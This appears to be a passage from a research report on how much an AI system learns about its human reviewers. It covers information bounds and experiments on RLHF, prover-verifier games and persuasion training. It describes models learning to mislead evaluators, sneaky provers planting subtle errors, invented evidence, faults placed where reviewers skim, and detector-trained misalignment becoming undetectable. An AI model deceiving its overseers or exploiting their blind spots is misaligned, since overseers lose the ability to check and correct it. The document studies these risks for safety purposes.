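In the last arrangement, the system produces, say, 16 designs without any access to the reader model, which then picks one. Each choice carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, and less if some designs were more likely to be picked from the start. Because the choice comes after the system has finished, this information reaches the system only if the developers feed it back, for example by training the system on the chosen designs. This is true however many choices the reader model makes.

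Selection can still mislead the engineers. Suppose several of the 16 designs share a fault, and one design's document describes it in an appendix. If the reader model picks the design with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to pick that design. The engineers would then receive designs with faults they tend to miss, although the system that made the designs has no information about readers. Withholding that information from the system therefore does not by itself keep the audit independent.

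### An upper bound on what can pass

Suppose that everything the system learns about the engineers comes from their recorded verdicts, the labels used to train the reader model. The information then moves along a chain:

readers → labels → reader model → system.

Each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. Write *I*(*A*; *B*) for the mutual information between *A* and *B*, the average number of bits by which observing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing cannot add information about the source:

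*I*(readers; system) ≤ *I*(readers; reader model) ≤ *I*(readers; labels).

The system therefore cannot learn more about the readers than the labels contain, however long it trains and however many queries it makes.

As a worked example, take 20,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them approvals. Chance flips each label with probability 0.1, perhaps because an engineer was tired or pressed the wrong button. Before anyone looks, a balanced label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew everything about the engineers' judgement still could not predict the flips, which leave an uncertainty of

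*H*(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Each label thus carries at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the readers, and all 20,000 carry at most about 10,600 bits. That is about 1,300 characters of plain text at 8 bits per character, or roughly half a page. The true figure would be lower, because many labels repeat the same information and verdicts also depend on whether the circuits work.

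This limit covers all four routes together. A training run that scores 100,000 designs on a 16-level scale could pass 400,000 bits through the reward, but at most 10,600 of those bits could be about the engineers. A query answered with a whole-number percentage passes up to 6.7 bits, so about 1,600 perfectly chosen queries could in principle extract everything the labels contain.

The limit rises whenever the engineers supply something new. If they choose among 16 designs themselves and the developers feed back 1,000 of these choices, the choices add at most 4,000 bits. Five more batches of 20,000 labels would add at most 53,000 bits. By contrast, the designers of a fixed vocabulary pass on a limited amount of information once, before the system produces anything.

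### When the system has other sources

The bound fails for a system pretrained on human text. Such text describes how people read, what they overlook and how engineers review each other's work, and this information reaches the system without going through the labels. The 10,600-bit limit then applies only to what the labels add.

A little information about a reviewer can matter a great deal to a system that already has models of human readers. Suppose it has learned from text to distinguish about 1,000 types of reviewer, each with a detailed set of habits. Ten bits are enough to identify a reviewer's type, which gives the system the whole profile. Thinking Machines Lab similarly describes the bits from a reward as identifying which of a set of possible reward functions is the real one. A restricted system has no such profiles and would have to build its picture of the engineers from the labels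 alone.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that rewards give language models far fewer bits than predicting text does, but that all of these bits concern the task. Pretrained models can therefore improve sharply in as few as ten training steps, whereas systems that learned Atari games from scratch needed vast amounts of play because the reward had to teach them everything. This contrast suggests that a restricted system would learn about its readers more slowly than a language model would.

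How much slower this is depends on what the system can already do. A circuit-design system that writes structured documents can produce sections and appendices before the reader model gives it any reward. Moving a fault from a section to an appendix may be a small change that a few bits of reward may be enough to teach.

The restricted system can also learn about people indirectly, through the reader model's pretraining. Developers often build reward models from pretrained language models, as in the summarisation work described earlier. A reader model built this way contains facts about people that the engineers' labels never recorded, and the system can learn some of them through the reward or through queries. The bound of 10,600 bits therefore holds only if neither the reader model nor the system has any other knowledge of people. Circuit data can also reveal information about people, because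 human-designed circuits show traces of how their designers work.

### Why a bit count does not measure danger

Suppose a document has eight sections and engineers read one of them much less carefully than the rest. Identifying that section takes 3 bits. If a system can choose where to put its faults, those 3 bits could be more useful to it than 1,000 bits about the engineers' taste in diagrams.

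Security researchers have met the same problem with leaked secrets. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss an example by Smith that compares two leaks, applied here to an 80-bit key. An occasional leak reveals the whole key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. A steady leak always reveals the first 11 bits. Measured by mutual information, the steady leak is slightly worse, at 11 bits against about 10.2 for the occasional one. But an attacker has at least a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the whole key after the occasional leak, and a chance of about 1 in 600 billion billion after the steady one.

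Issa and colleagues therefore propose another measure, maximal leakage. A leak of ℓ bits can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing any fact about the secret by at most 2^ℓ. Mutual information is never larger than maximal leakage and is often smaller. For labels with a 10% chance of flipping, maximal leakage is up to log₂(2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85 bits per label, or about 17,000 bits in total, compared with 10,600 bits of mutual information. A choice among 16 designs can still leak at most 4 bits, but that is enough to raise the chance of guessing a fact about the engineers from 1 in 16 to 1. Maximal leakage gives a safer limit on what someone could guess, but it does not measure how much harm a correct guess would allow.

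Another reason for caution is that the data-processing bound limits which facts about the engineers can reach the system, but not how many uses the system can find for them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer gains no information by working out the consequences of known facts, but real systems do learn this way. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human using only the rules of its games and its own play. Similarly, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries needed only a very small model of people's choices to find effective tactics against them.

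The bound is therefore most useful when it is very low. If the labels contain almost no information about where engineers overlook faults, no amount of training on them can supply that information. With a bound of thousands of bits, the system could still learn many dangerous facts.

### Feedback on results and feedback on process

How much a system learns about people also depends on what its overseers give feedback on. Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed this in a recorded conversation in February 2021. They mainly considered iterated amplification, a training method in which people break hard problems into easier ones and the system learns from how they do it.

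Shah initially held that how much information a system needs about people depends mainly on its task. A system that does physics needs little, whoever gives the feedback, while one that does marketing needs a lot. Garrabrant replied that overseeing a system's reasoning exposes it to information about people even when its task doesn't involve them. A person judging how a system solves differential equations draws on more than knowledge of equations, and the system learns from those judgements.

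Shah came to accept this. In Shah's restatement, feedback on results can be nearly independent of humans, but feedback on how the system reached them (process-level feedback) carries much more information about humans, unless people have some correct way of giving it that does not depend on being human. Shah guessed that for physics, process-level feedback would multiply the information about humans by ten, and immediately said that the number was made up. For sales or marketing, which already involve people heavily, Shah thought the increase might be 1%. The figures are not evidence, but the reasoning behind them is sound. When a task involves people less, a larger share of the system's information about them comes from feedback, so this is a particular concern for restricted systems.

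In the circuit case, a simulator that measures speed, power and errors gives feedback on results, which reveals almost nothing about the engineers except what they wrote in the specification. An engineer who marks each of 50 design steps as sensible or not gives feedback on the process. Those marks could carry up to 50 bits per design, compared with 1 bit for a single verdict, and would also show how engineers think about circuits.

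However, process-level feedback can come from a program. A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof without conveying anything about human readers. Feedback on results can still contain information about people. A reward for readable documents is based on the finished document, but it is meant to convey what people find readable. Adding a reader model therefore removes much of the independence that Shah attributed to feedback on results, even if nobody ever comments on the system's reasoning.

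Garrabrant acknowledged that withholding process-level feedback is also risky, because the system might have to search for its own ways of reasoning by something like evolution, and people might struggle to understand what it found. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation and did not claim to know which was greater. Shah thought keeping human oversight of the process was far more likely to succeed.

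Donald Hobson, an audience member, suggested refining the measure of a system's information about people by conditioning it on physics and other background facts. A good circuit design shares information with the engineers' approval because both depend on how circuits behave. Only the information that remains once the facts about circuits are known is about the engineers.

### Pressure inside and outside the training loop

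Engineers' judgements can also shape a system from outside its training, when developers keep rebuilding it until the engineers approve. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, consider this outer-loop optimisation weaker than pressure inside the training loop. In the circuit case, a training run might score 100,000 designs. The developers might rebuild the system only ten times, and ten decisions to accept or reject it convey at most 10 bits of information.

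A worked example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that the difference is more than a matter of frequency. Suppose that 10% of developers' ideas for training an AI produce an aligned system, one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights of any misaligned system that fails would let it pass. If the developers train a system to pass the test, they will probably just make its misalignment undetectable, and the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead test only at the end, discard any system that fails and start again with another random idea, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule.

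The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave. The advantage also shrinks when good systems are rare or the test is weak. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, testing at the end raises the chance of alignment only to about 2%. A commenter objected that the ideas would probably succeed or fail together, which would make trying another one less useful. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of alignment, some of which are better used in training and others held back for testing.

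If every version of the circuit-design system has a serious flaw, engineers who keep rejecting versions and reviewing new ones may eventually approve one by mistake, even if no version has any information about them. Suppose they miss the flaw 10% of the time, independently for each version. The chance that they approve at least one of ten versions is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The comparison also assumes that the developers start afresh after each rejection, but in practice they usually try to find out what went wrong. If they learn that the engineers objected to a fault on page 2 and adjust the system until that objection disappears, they may pass on far more information than the single bit in the rejection. Outer-loop pressure is most clearly the weaker kind when developers discard rejected systems without using the engineers' objections to repair them. That is also the least efficient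 way to work, because it discards information that would help them build a better system.

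## Experiments on systems trained against predicted human judgement

Several research teams have trained AI systems on rewards that predict human judgement and then shown the outputs to real people. People judged the outputs more accurately after some of this training and less accurately after other training, depending on what the reward favoured. All the systems were language models pretrained on human text or code, so they may have known a lot about readers before this training. The experiments therefore show how such training can affect the people who check the work, but not how much a restricted system would learn from it.

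### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result. The study tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model better at getting wrong answers past people, even when nobody intends this. It distinguished three rewards. The oracle reward is whether the output is correct. The human reward is the verdict of one evaluator with limited time. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for that verdict, and only this reward is used to train the model.

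In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues used two learned training rewards for this task, one based on people's judgements of answers and arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output.

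For the question-answering task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False-approval rate before | False-approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
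| Question answering, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness (*c* in the approval formula given earlier) barely changed in any of the three cases, while *f* rose by up to 24.1 points in question answering and 18.3 in programming. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on programs from the trained model, though they were no less careful, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

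The trained question-answering model was better than the untrained one at inventing or selecting evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found it less convincing.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the oracle reward. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-approval rate increased much less than it had under the original training rewards. So reinforcement learning alone does not explain the large increases in false approval, which depended on the gap between those original rewards and the truth. In question answering, the control models' arguments were often unconvincing because the oracle reward depended only on the answer, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

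### A reward written by hand

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they used a rule instead, based on watching how their evaluators worked. The evaluators often relied on simple unit tests. They wrote 2.4 per program on average and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore rewards a program if it passes the two simplest tests for its problem. A test counts as simpler if more of the untrained model's programs passed it.

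This rule predicted the evaluators' verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation between one human's verdicts and another's was 0.63, and the correlation between human verdicts and true correctness was 0.49.

A proxy can therefore have the same blind spots as human readers even if no part of it is learned. The designers found that evaluators test programs on a few easy inputs, and they wrote this fact about the evaluation procedure into the reward themselves. Anyone can read a hand-written rule and see that it ignores difficult inputs, which is an advantage over a learned reader model. But this helps only if someone looks for the omission and corrects it.

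The rule doesn't mention people, and a model could not work out from it that evaluators exist. A developer who had never watched an evaluator could have produced much the same reward by writing two easy tests per problem to save time. In both cases, training would favour programs that work on easy inputs, whether or not they fail on the difficult ones that evaluators seldom tried.

After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that a program that handles easy inputs correctly will pass most easy tests, whoever writes them. If so, the model's behaviour suits evaluators who write easy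 tests, but the model doesn't have to represent the fact that they do.

Wen and colleagues examined the model's internal states by adapting a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. On their own trained model, the probe did little better than chance. Because it was built to detect bad output, its failure does not show whether the model held any information about evaluators. To find out, they could have told the model that evaluators would now test large inputs and checked whether its errors moved elsewhere without further training.

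### The dispute over question answering

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems in the question-answering task. The code cut the passages so short that, by another language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models did not receive the passages. Usually, neither the model nor the reward models had enough information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could do little except make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

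They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model but the passage cut as before, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

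This is strong evidence against treating the question-answering result as typical of RLHF. It is less informative about false approvals, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and it is unknown whether its arguments for those answers became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three settings.

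A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software commonly truncates inputs. However, their evaluators had the passage, though only for three minutes.

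*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the idea that missing information makes the problem worse. It compared cases where a model had no information about a feature with cases where it had been told the feature was absent. RLHF increased the model's false or unfounded positive claims in both, but significantly more where the model had no information.

A circuit-design system would have a better chance of earning approval honestly than the question-answering model, because it can simulate its designs. But its reader model might be no better than Wen and colleagues' reward models at judging accuracy. If the reader model receives only the document and not the circuit, it cannot distinguish an accurate description from a false one, and the developers would have to check the description against the circuit separately.

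The programming result is more relevant to technical systems, and the critique weakens it less. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Even so, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect.

### Verifiers trained only on correctness

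A reward can also make outputs easier for people to check without using any records of human judgement. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, showed this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Apart from a term that keeps scores near zero, the verifier's loss was

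loss = −log σ(*V*(correct) − *V*(incorrect)),

where *V* is the verifier's score. This is the same form as the loss for comparing summaries, except that the known answer to the problem, and not a labeller's choice, decides which solution should score higher.

The prover had two roles, set by its prompt. Training favoured correct solutions with high verifier scores in the helpful role, and wrong solutions with high scores in the sneaky role. Each training round began with a new verifier, whose training data included solutions from earlier provers, including those that had fooled earlier verifiers. Ideally, the verifier would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. The verifiers fell short of this, but sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the later ones.

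In the main human test, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements, with at most 45 seconds for each solution. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correctness alone, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the reward included the verifier's score, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from one round to the next. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's and were correct much more often. But this prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness.

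With the sneaky prover, contractors instead became less accurate at judging solutions over the rounds. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle one, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The evidence for this effect is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

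Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions made readable for a small model were also more readable for people. This is probably because small models and hurried people share some limits. Both can follow a step-by-step solution, and both can miss a single error in an otherwise sound one. A verifier can therefore share some human blind spots without being fitted to human readers, and a system that learns to exploit the verifier may also mislead people. But such a verifier would probably not reproduce habits specific to one group of readers, such as the engineers' habit of skimming appendices.

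The match depended on the verifier's size. Training worked with verifiers that had used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It became unstable when they had used only a ten-thousandth, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings may explain these failures.

Both the prover and the verifier had other sources of information about people. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family and had additional training on maths that included human-written proofs, so the verifier's scores may partly reflect how people usually write solutions. The prompts also asked the prover to maximise the user's understanding and, in the sneaky role, said it would receive negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. The prover may have used these instructions along with what it had learned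 about readers in pretraining, and the human results do not show how much of the effect came from these sources rather than from the verifier's scores.

The experiment shows that developers can improve readability without collecting verdicts from readers, but not that they can do so without any information about people. For a restricted system, developers would have to train the verifier from scratch on material such as formal proofs or circuits. The verifier might still favour short, orderly arguments, because these are easier for any small model to check, but whether people would also find them easier is an open question.

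Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding only the verifier's score, without checking whether solutions were correct. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This result also comes from the pilot, but it suggests that a reward needs to combine the verifier's score with an independent check on correctness.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a reward that scores a language model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well an external simulator, which can be a piece of code, uses the explanation to predict what the model does. In a similar reward for circuits, a program would predict a circuit's outputs from the document alone, and its predictions would be compared with a simulation of the circuit. This would reward informative documents without using any engineer's verdict, though a document that is clear to the program could still be unreadable for an engineer.

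### A simulator of human decisions as the reward

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the learned reader model in the circuit example. Volunteers read short social-media posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. Alongside each post they saw a list of hints about features to look for, none of which stated an answer.

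Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people who saw hints written by three leading language models. The hints were almost useless, and people were right only 51.3% of the time. They then trained a simulator to predict these decisions. A frozen language model, Qwen 3.6, converted each post and its hints into a list of 5,120 numbers, and five small networks used them to predict how likely people were to answer "AI".

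On new posts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. People disagree even when they see the same post and hints, so the researchers estimated that a perfect model could reach only 72.9% without information about the individual. A version that saw the posts without the hints reached 60.8%, which shows that the simulator had learned how hints affect people's decisions.

The researchers then used the simulator to train another copy of Qwen 3.6 to write hints. If *q* is the predicted probability that a reader makes the correct decision, the reward, before small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model, was

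*r* = max(1 + log *q*, −5).

With natural logarithms, the reward is about 0.89 for a hint list that gives readers a 90% chance of being right, 0.31 for one that gives them a 50% chance, and −1.30 for one that gives them a 10% chance. Wen and colleagues' learned rewards favoured outputs that people would accept or prefer. The reward here instead compares the predicted decision with the truth, so a hint that exploits a blind spot to mislead people lowers the reward.

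Shu and colleagues tested the new hints on 693 people. After adjusting for differences between posts and between participants, they estimated that people were right 63.7% of the time. They compared this with three other ways of training the same model:

- When the reward was based on decisions that a language model had made in place of people, human accuracy was 55.1%.
- When the reward was for classifying the posts correctly itself, it was 54.6%.
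- When training used another model's preferences between hints, it was 51.0%.

The comparison with artificial decisions is the most useful because Shu and colleagues changed only the source of the decisions. The language model that stood in for people was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than real participants, so a simulator trained on its decisions was a poor guide to who needed help and with what. Training the simulator on real decisions improved human accuracy by almost 9 points over training it on artificial ones. This is good evidence that information about actual readers passed through the reward and changed what the system wrote. The amount of new information was modest, since by the bound described earlier, 21,263 yes-or-no decisions carry at most 21,263 bits about the people who made them, or about 2,700 characters of plain text.

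It is less clear what the trained model learned about people. In the earlier decisions, when an AI had written the post and the hints drew attention to AI-like features, such as neatly balanced phrasing, people were right 65.3% of the time. When the hints for such posts drew attention to human-like features, such as informal language, they were right only 37.3% of the time. People seem to have followed the hints. A model could therefore raise their accuracy by working out whether a human or an AI wrote the post and choosing hints that point to the right answer, without needing an internal representation of readers.

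If this explanation is right, people may have become more accurate without becoming better judges, because the hints that helped them would mislead them when the model is wrong. Engineers who followed a well-written circuit document in the same way would provide little independent checking, even if their verdicts became more accurate on average.

### One model of people, used for and against them

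Developers who know the truth during training can use a reader model to help people, but someone else could use the same model to mislead them. Li and Yin (2024) did both in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants made decisions, such as judging whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of an AI's recommendation and an explanation showing how much each piece of information had contributed to it.

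Li and Yin trained a small network for each of four tasks to predict people's decisions from all of this. Only 42 to 80 participants supplied the data for each task, and the networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. Li and Yin then started from random contribution scores and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The scores had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but the procedure had no access to the AI, so the scores could not faithfully describe its reasoning.

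Explanations altered to bias people against a particular group made their decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. Explanations altered to lead people towards a better estimate of the truth significantly improved their accuracy in three of the four. People rated both kinds about as transparent and useful as standard explanations. Developers therefore cannot rely on readers' impressions to find out whether a reader model is helping or misleading those readers. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without describing how the AI reached its recommendation.

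The small network held all the information about people, and the search procedure only used its predictions. A restricted system that can query a reader model freely could exploit readers in the same way without storing anything about them.

### Simulated audiences

Many recent experiments use language models as the audience because people are slow and expensive. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work suggesting that training with simulated users is promising. These experiments show what a reward based on an audience's reactions encourages, but they do not measure its effect on people.

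*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played a juror and reported, after each of three arguments, how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

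When the smaller of the two main models was trained against a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the average increase went from 0.49 to 0.86. The model also invented more claims per case, up from about one to more than six. Models trained against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, used false information less often than those trained against the stubborn one. The models' behaviour fitted the juror they were trained against, as one would expect from selection alone.

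Wei, Desai and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own inventions. They showed each model invented claims alongside the list of evidence and asked whether the claims were true. As training progressed, the models accepted more of the same false claims as true, especially when the question came in the middle of the prosecutor's argument. The models had become better at persuading the juror with false claims but worse at identifying them, so some of the inventions were probably errors and not deliberate lies. The test only covered what the models knew about the evidence, and they may still have learned something about the juror.

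Wei, Desai and colleagues then trained models to detect invented claims while also rewarding them for persuasion. Detection became almost perfect, but the models used about as many manipulative or dishonest tactics as before. Directly penalising these tactics reduced them by more than half, though the models also gained less in persuasiveness. A model's ability to recognise a falsehood did not reliably predict whether it would use one. The same may be true of facts about readers. If so, developers could not conclude that a system's outputs don't exploit such a fact just because the system fails to recognise it.

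People may not react as the simulated juror did. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains AI agents with simulated users based partly on human conversations, tested its agents on a panel of nine simulated users. It acknowledges that transfer to people is untested and that simulators from different model families may share biases. Shu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the difference between simulated and real people can be large, since their artificial readers were far more accurate than real ones and led to much less helpful hints. An artificial reader may therefore teach a restricted system less about its actual overseers than a model trained on their verdicts would, but it may also do less to make the system's work readable for them.

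## What a fixed vocabulary reveals about its designers

A fixed vocabulary can make outputs readable without any model of a reader. The developers reward the system for designs that are short when written in the vocabulary's building blocks, and a simple program can compute this reward. But people chose the blocks, so the vocabulary contains some information about what they find natural.

### Description length and the choice of language

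The description length of an object is the length of the shortest text that produces it in a given language. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001 throughout. A one-line program can print it, so its description length is small. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence.

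The length depends on the language, but a result called the invariance theorem limits how much. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves it in a few lines. A general-purpose language B can run a program written in language A if an interpreter comes with it, meaning a program in B that carries out instructions written in A. The interpreter has a fixed length, whatever the object. Descriptions in B therefore need to be longer than those in A by at most that length, and the same holds in the other direction. If *C*(*x*) is the description length of an object *x*, then for every *x*

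|*C*_A(*x*) − *C*_B(*x*)| ≤ *b*,

where the constant *b* depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

The constant hardly matters for long objects. Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. But hundreds of bits can determine the result for short objects. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short sequences, calls this a fundamental problem, because for any given sequence there is some machine on which it has minimal complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to construct a language that makes a chosen sequence simple by definition, by adding a rule to an ordinary language that a certain very short program stands for a long one that prints the sequence.

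The same thing can happen with circuits. Suppose two designs do the same job, one with a multiplier and the other by looking up answers in a table. In a vocabulary that has a multiplier block, the multiplier design takes 5 lines and the table design takes 20. In a vocabulary without one, the system must define the multiplier in 60 extra lines, so the multiplier design takes 65 lines and the table design still takes 20. A reward for short descriptions would therefore favour the multiplier in one vocabulary and the table in the other. In a design of 10,000 lines, the same definition would change the length by less than 1%.

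The theorem covers only general-purpose languages, in which the system can define whatever is missing. If the rules forbid new definitions, the system has to write out each multiplier in full, and a design with 100 multipliers grows by 6,000 lines instead of 60. The designers' choice of blocks then affects long designs as well as short ones.

### Counting what the choice conveys

The choice of blocks is a small, frozen statement about what its authors find natural, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose the designers pick 64 blocks from an existing catalogue of 1,024. Naming one block takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so naming 64 in order takes 640 bits. The order means nothing, and ignoring it saves about 296 bits. Ruling out repeated choices saves about 3 more. The exact figure is the logarithm of the number of possible vocabularies:

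log₂ (1,024 choose 64) ≈ 341 bits.

That is about 43 characters of plain text. The system receives this information once, however long it trains. The 20,000 verdicts in the earlier example could carry up to 10,600 bits, and each new batch could add more.

Much of the 341 bits is about circuits, not the designers. Almost any designer would include an adder and a register, because so many useful circuits need them.

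However, the calculation excludes the information in the catalogue itself, which people compiled and whose blocks they defined. If the designers instead write 64 new blocks and define each in 500 characters, the definitions could contain up to 256,000 bits. Nearly all of this would describe circuits, but the total would be too large to guarantee that the part about people is small. Rules for combining blocks usually add little. For example, a limit on the number of blocks in a module, chosen from 16 possible values, adds 4 bits.

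Of the three kinds of fact about overseers, a vocabulary is most likely to contain reading facts. A limit of seven blocks per module, for example, suggests that readers struggle with more, since the physics of circuits doesn't require such a limit. The vocabulary contains procedure facts only if the designers put them there, perhaps by capping documents at the length an engineer can read in forty minutes. It is very unlikely to contain position facts, such as whether a review is under way, because the list of blocks is the same either way.

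The earlier example of the carelessly read section showed that 3 bits can be enough to do harm, so 341 bits is not automatically safe. The vocabulary has two other advantages. Its reading facts mostly concern what the designers expect people to manage, and a first version contains no record of the faults that engineers actually missed. The designers can also check what each of the 64 entries reveals, which is far harder to do with the weights of a learned reader model.

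Mathematics is a real example of a vocabulary that people built for themselves. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that mathematical definitions have to mark useful landmarks without overloading human memory. Their simplest case is number notation. Someone who could write only ones would need a million marks for a million, while decimal notation needs seven digits. Aksenov and colleagues prove that every base from two upwards gives an exponential saving like this, so the saving does not explain why people settled on ten. That choice probably reflects the number of human fingers, which is a very small fact about people in a notation that is otherwise about numbers.

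Nested definitions may reveal even less. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI agents will also need mathematics that compresses well, because even an agent a billion times faster than a person could not handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A layered vocabulary therefore suggests a reader with limited capacity, but not necessarily a human one.

### What colour words reveal

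Vocabularies that developed through everyday use can contain much more information about people, and researchers have studied colour words especially closely. For the World Color Survey, speakers of many languages, mostly from pre-industrial societies, named 320 coloured chips. One analysis grouped their colour terms by the chips each covered and found that terms tend not to cover both warm and cool colours.

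Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues (2011), in *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, compared this border with the two main colour signals from the eye. One is the difference between the responses of light-sensitive cells tuned to long wavelengths and those tuned to medium wavelengths. Its sign matched the chip's side of the border for 304 of the 320 chips, while the other signal matched for only 196. Someone who had only the naming records could therefore have found a boundary that closely follows a feature of human vision.

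Colour vision alone probably does not produce such categories. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested macaque monkeys, which encode colour as humans do, and found no colour categories that the monkeys shared, although one monkey had a category of its own. This suggests that shared categories also require language or something like it. Colour terms may also reflect what a community needs to tell apart. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* hypothesises that industrialised societies need finer distinctions because they have to tell apart goods in many similar shades. By the same reasoning, a circuit vocabulary with nine kinds of memory block and one kind of filter would suggest what its designers usually build.

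Language models can recover some of this structure from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours identified only by codes. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and a map based on them reproduced the colour wheel. For musical notes the correlation was 0.92, and the models gave higher similarity ratings to notes an octave apart, as Western listeners do. Agreement was weaker for taste and for the sound of different instruments. The prompts included three real human ratings, and the training text presumably contained descriptions of colour wheels and octaves. The study therefore shows how much information about perception a large body of human writing contains, far more than a list of 64 names could.

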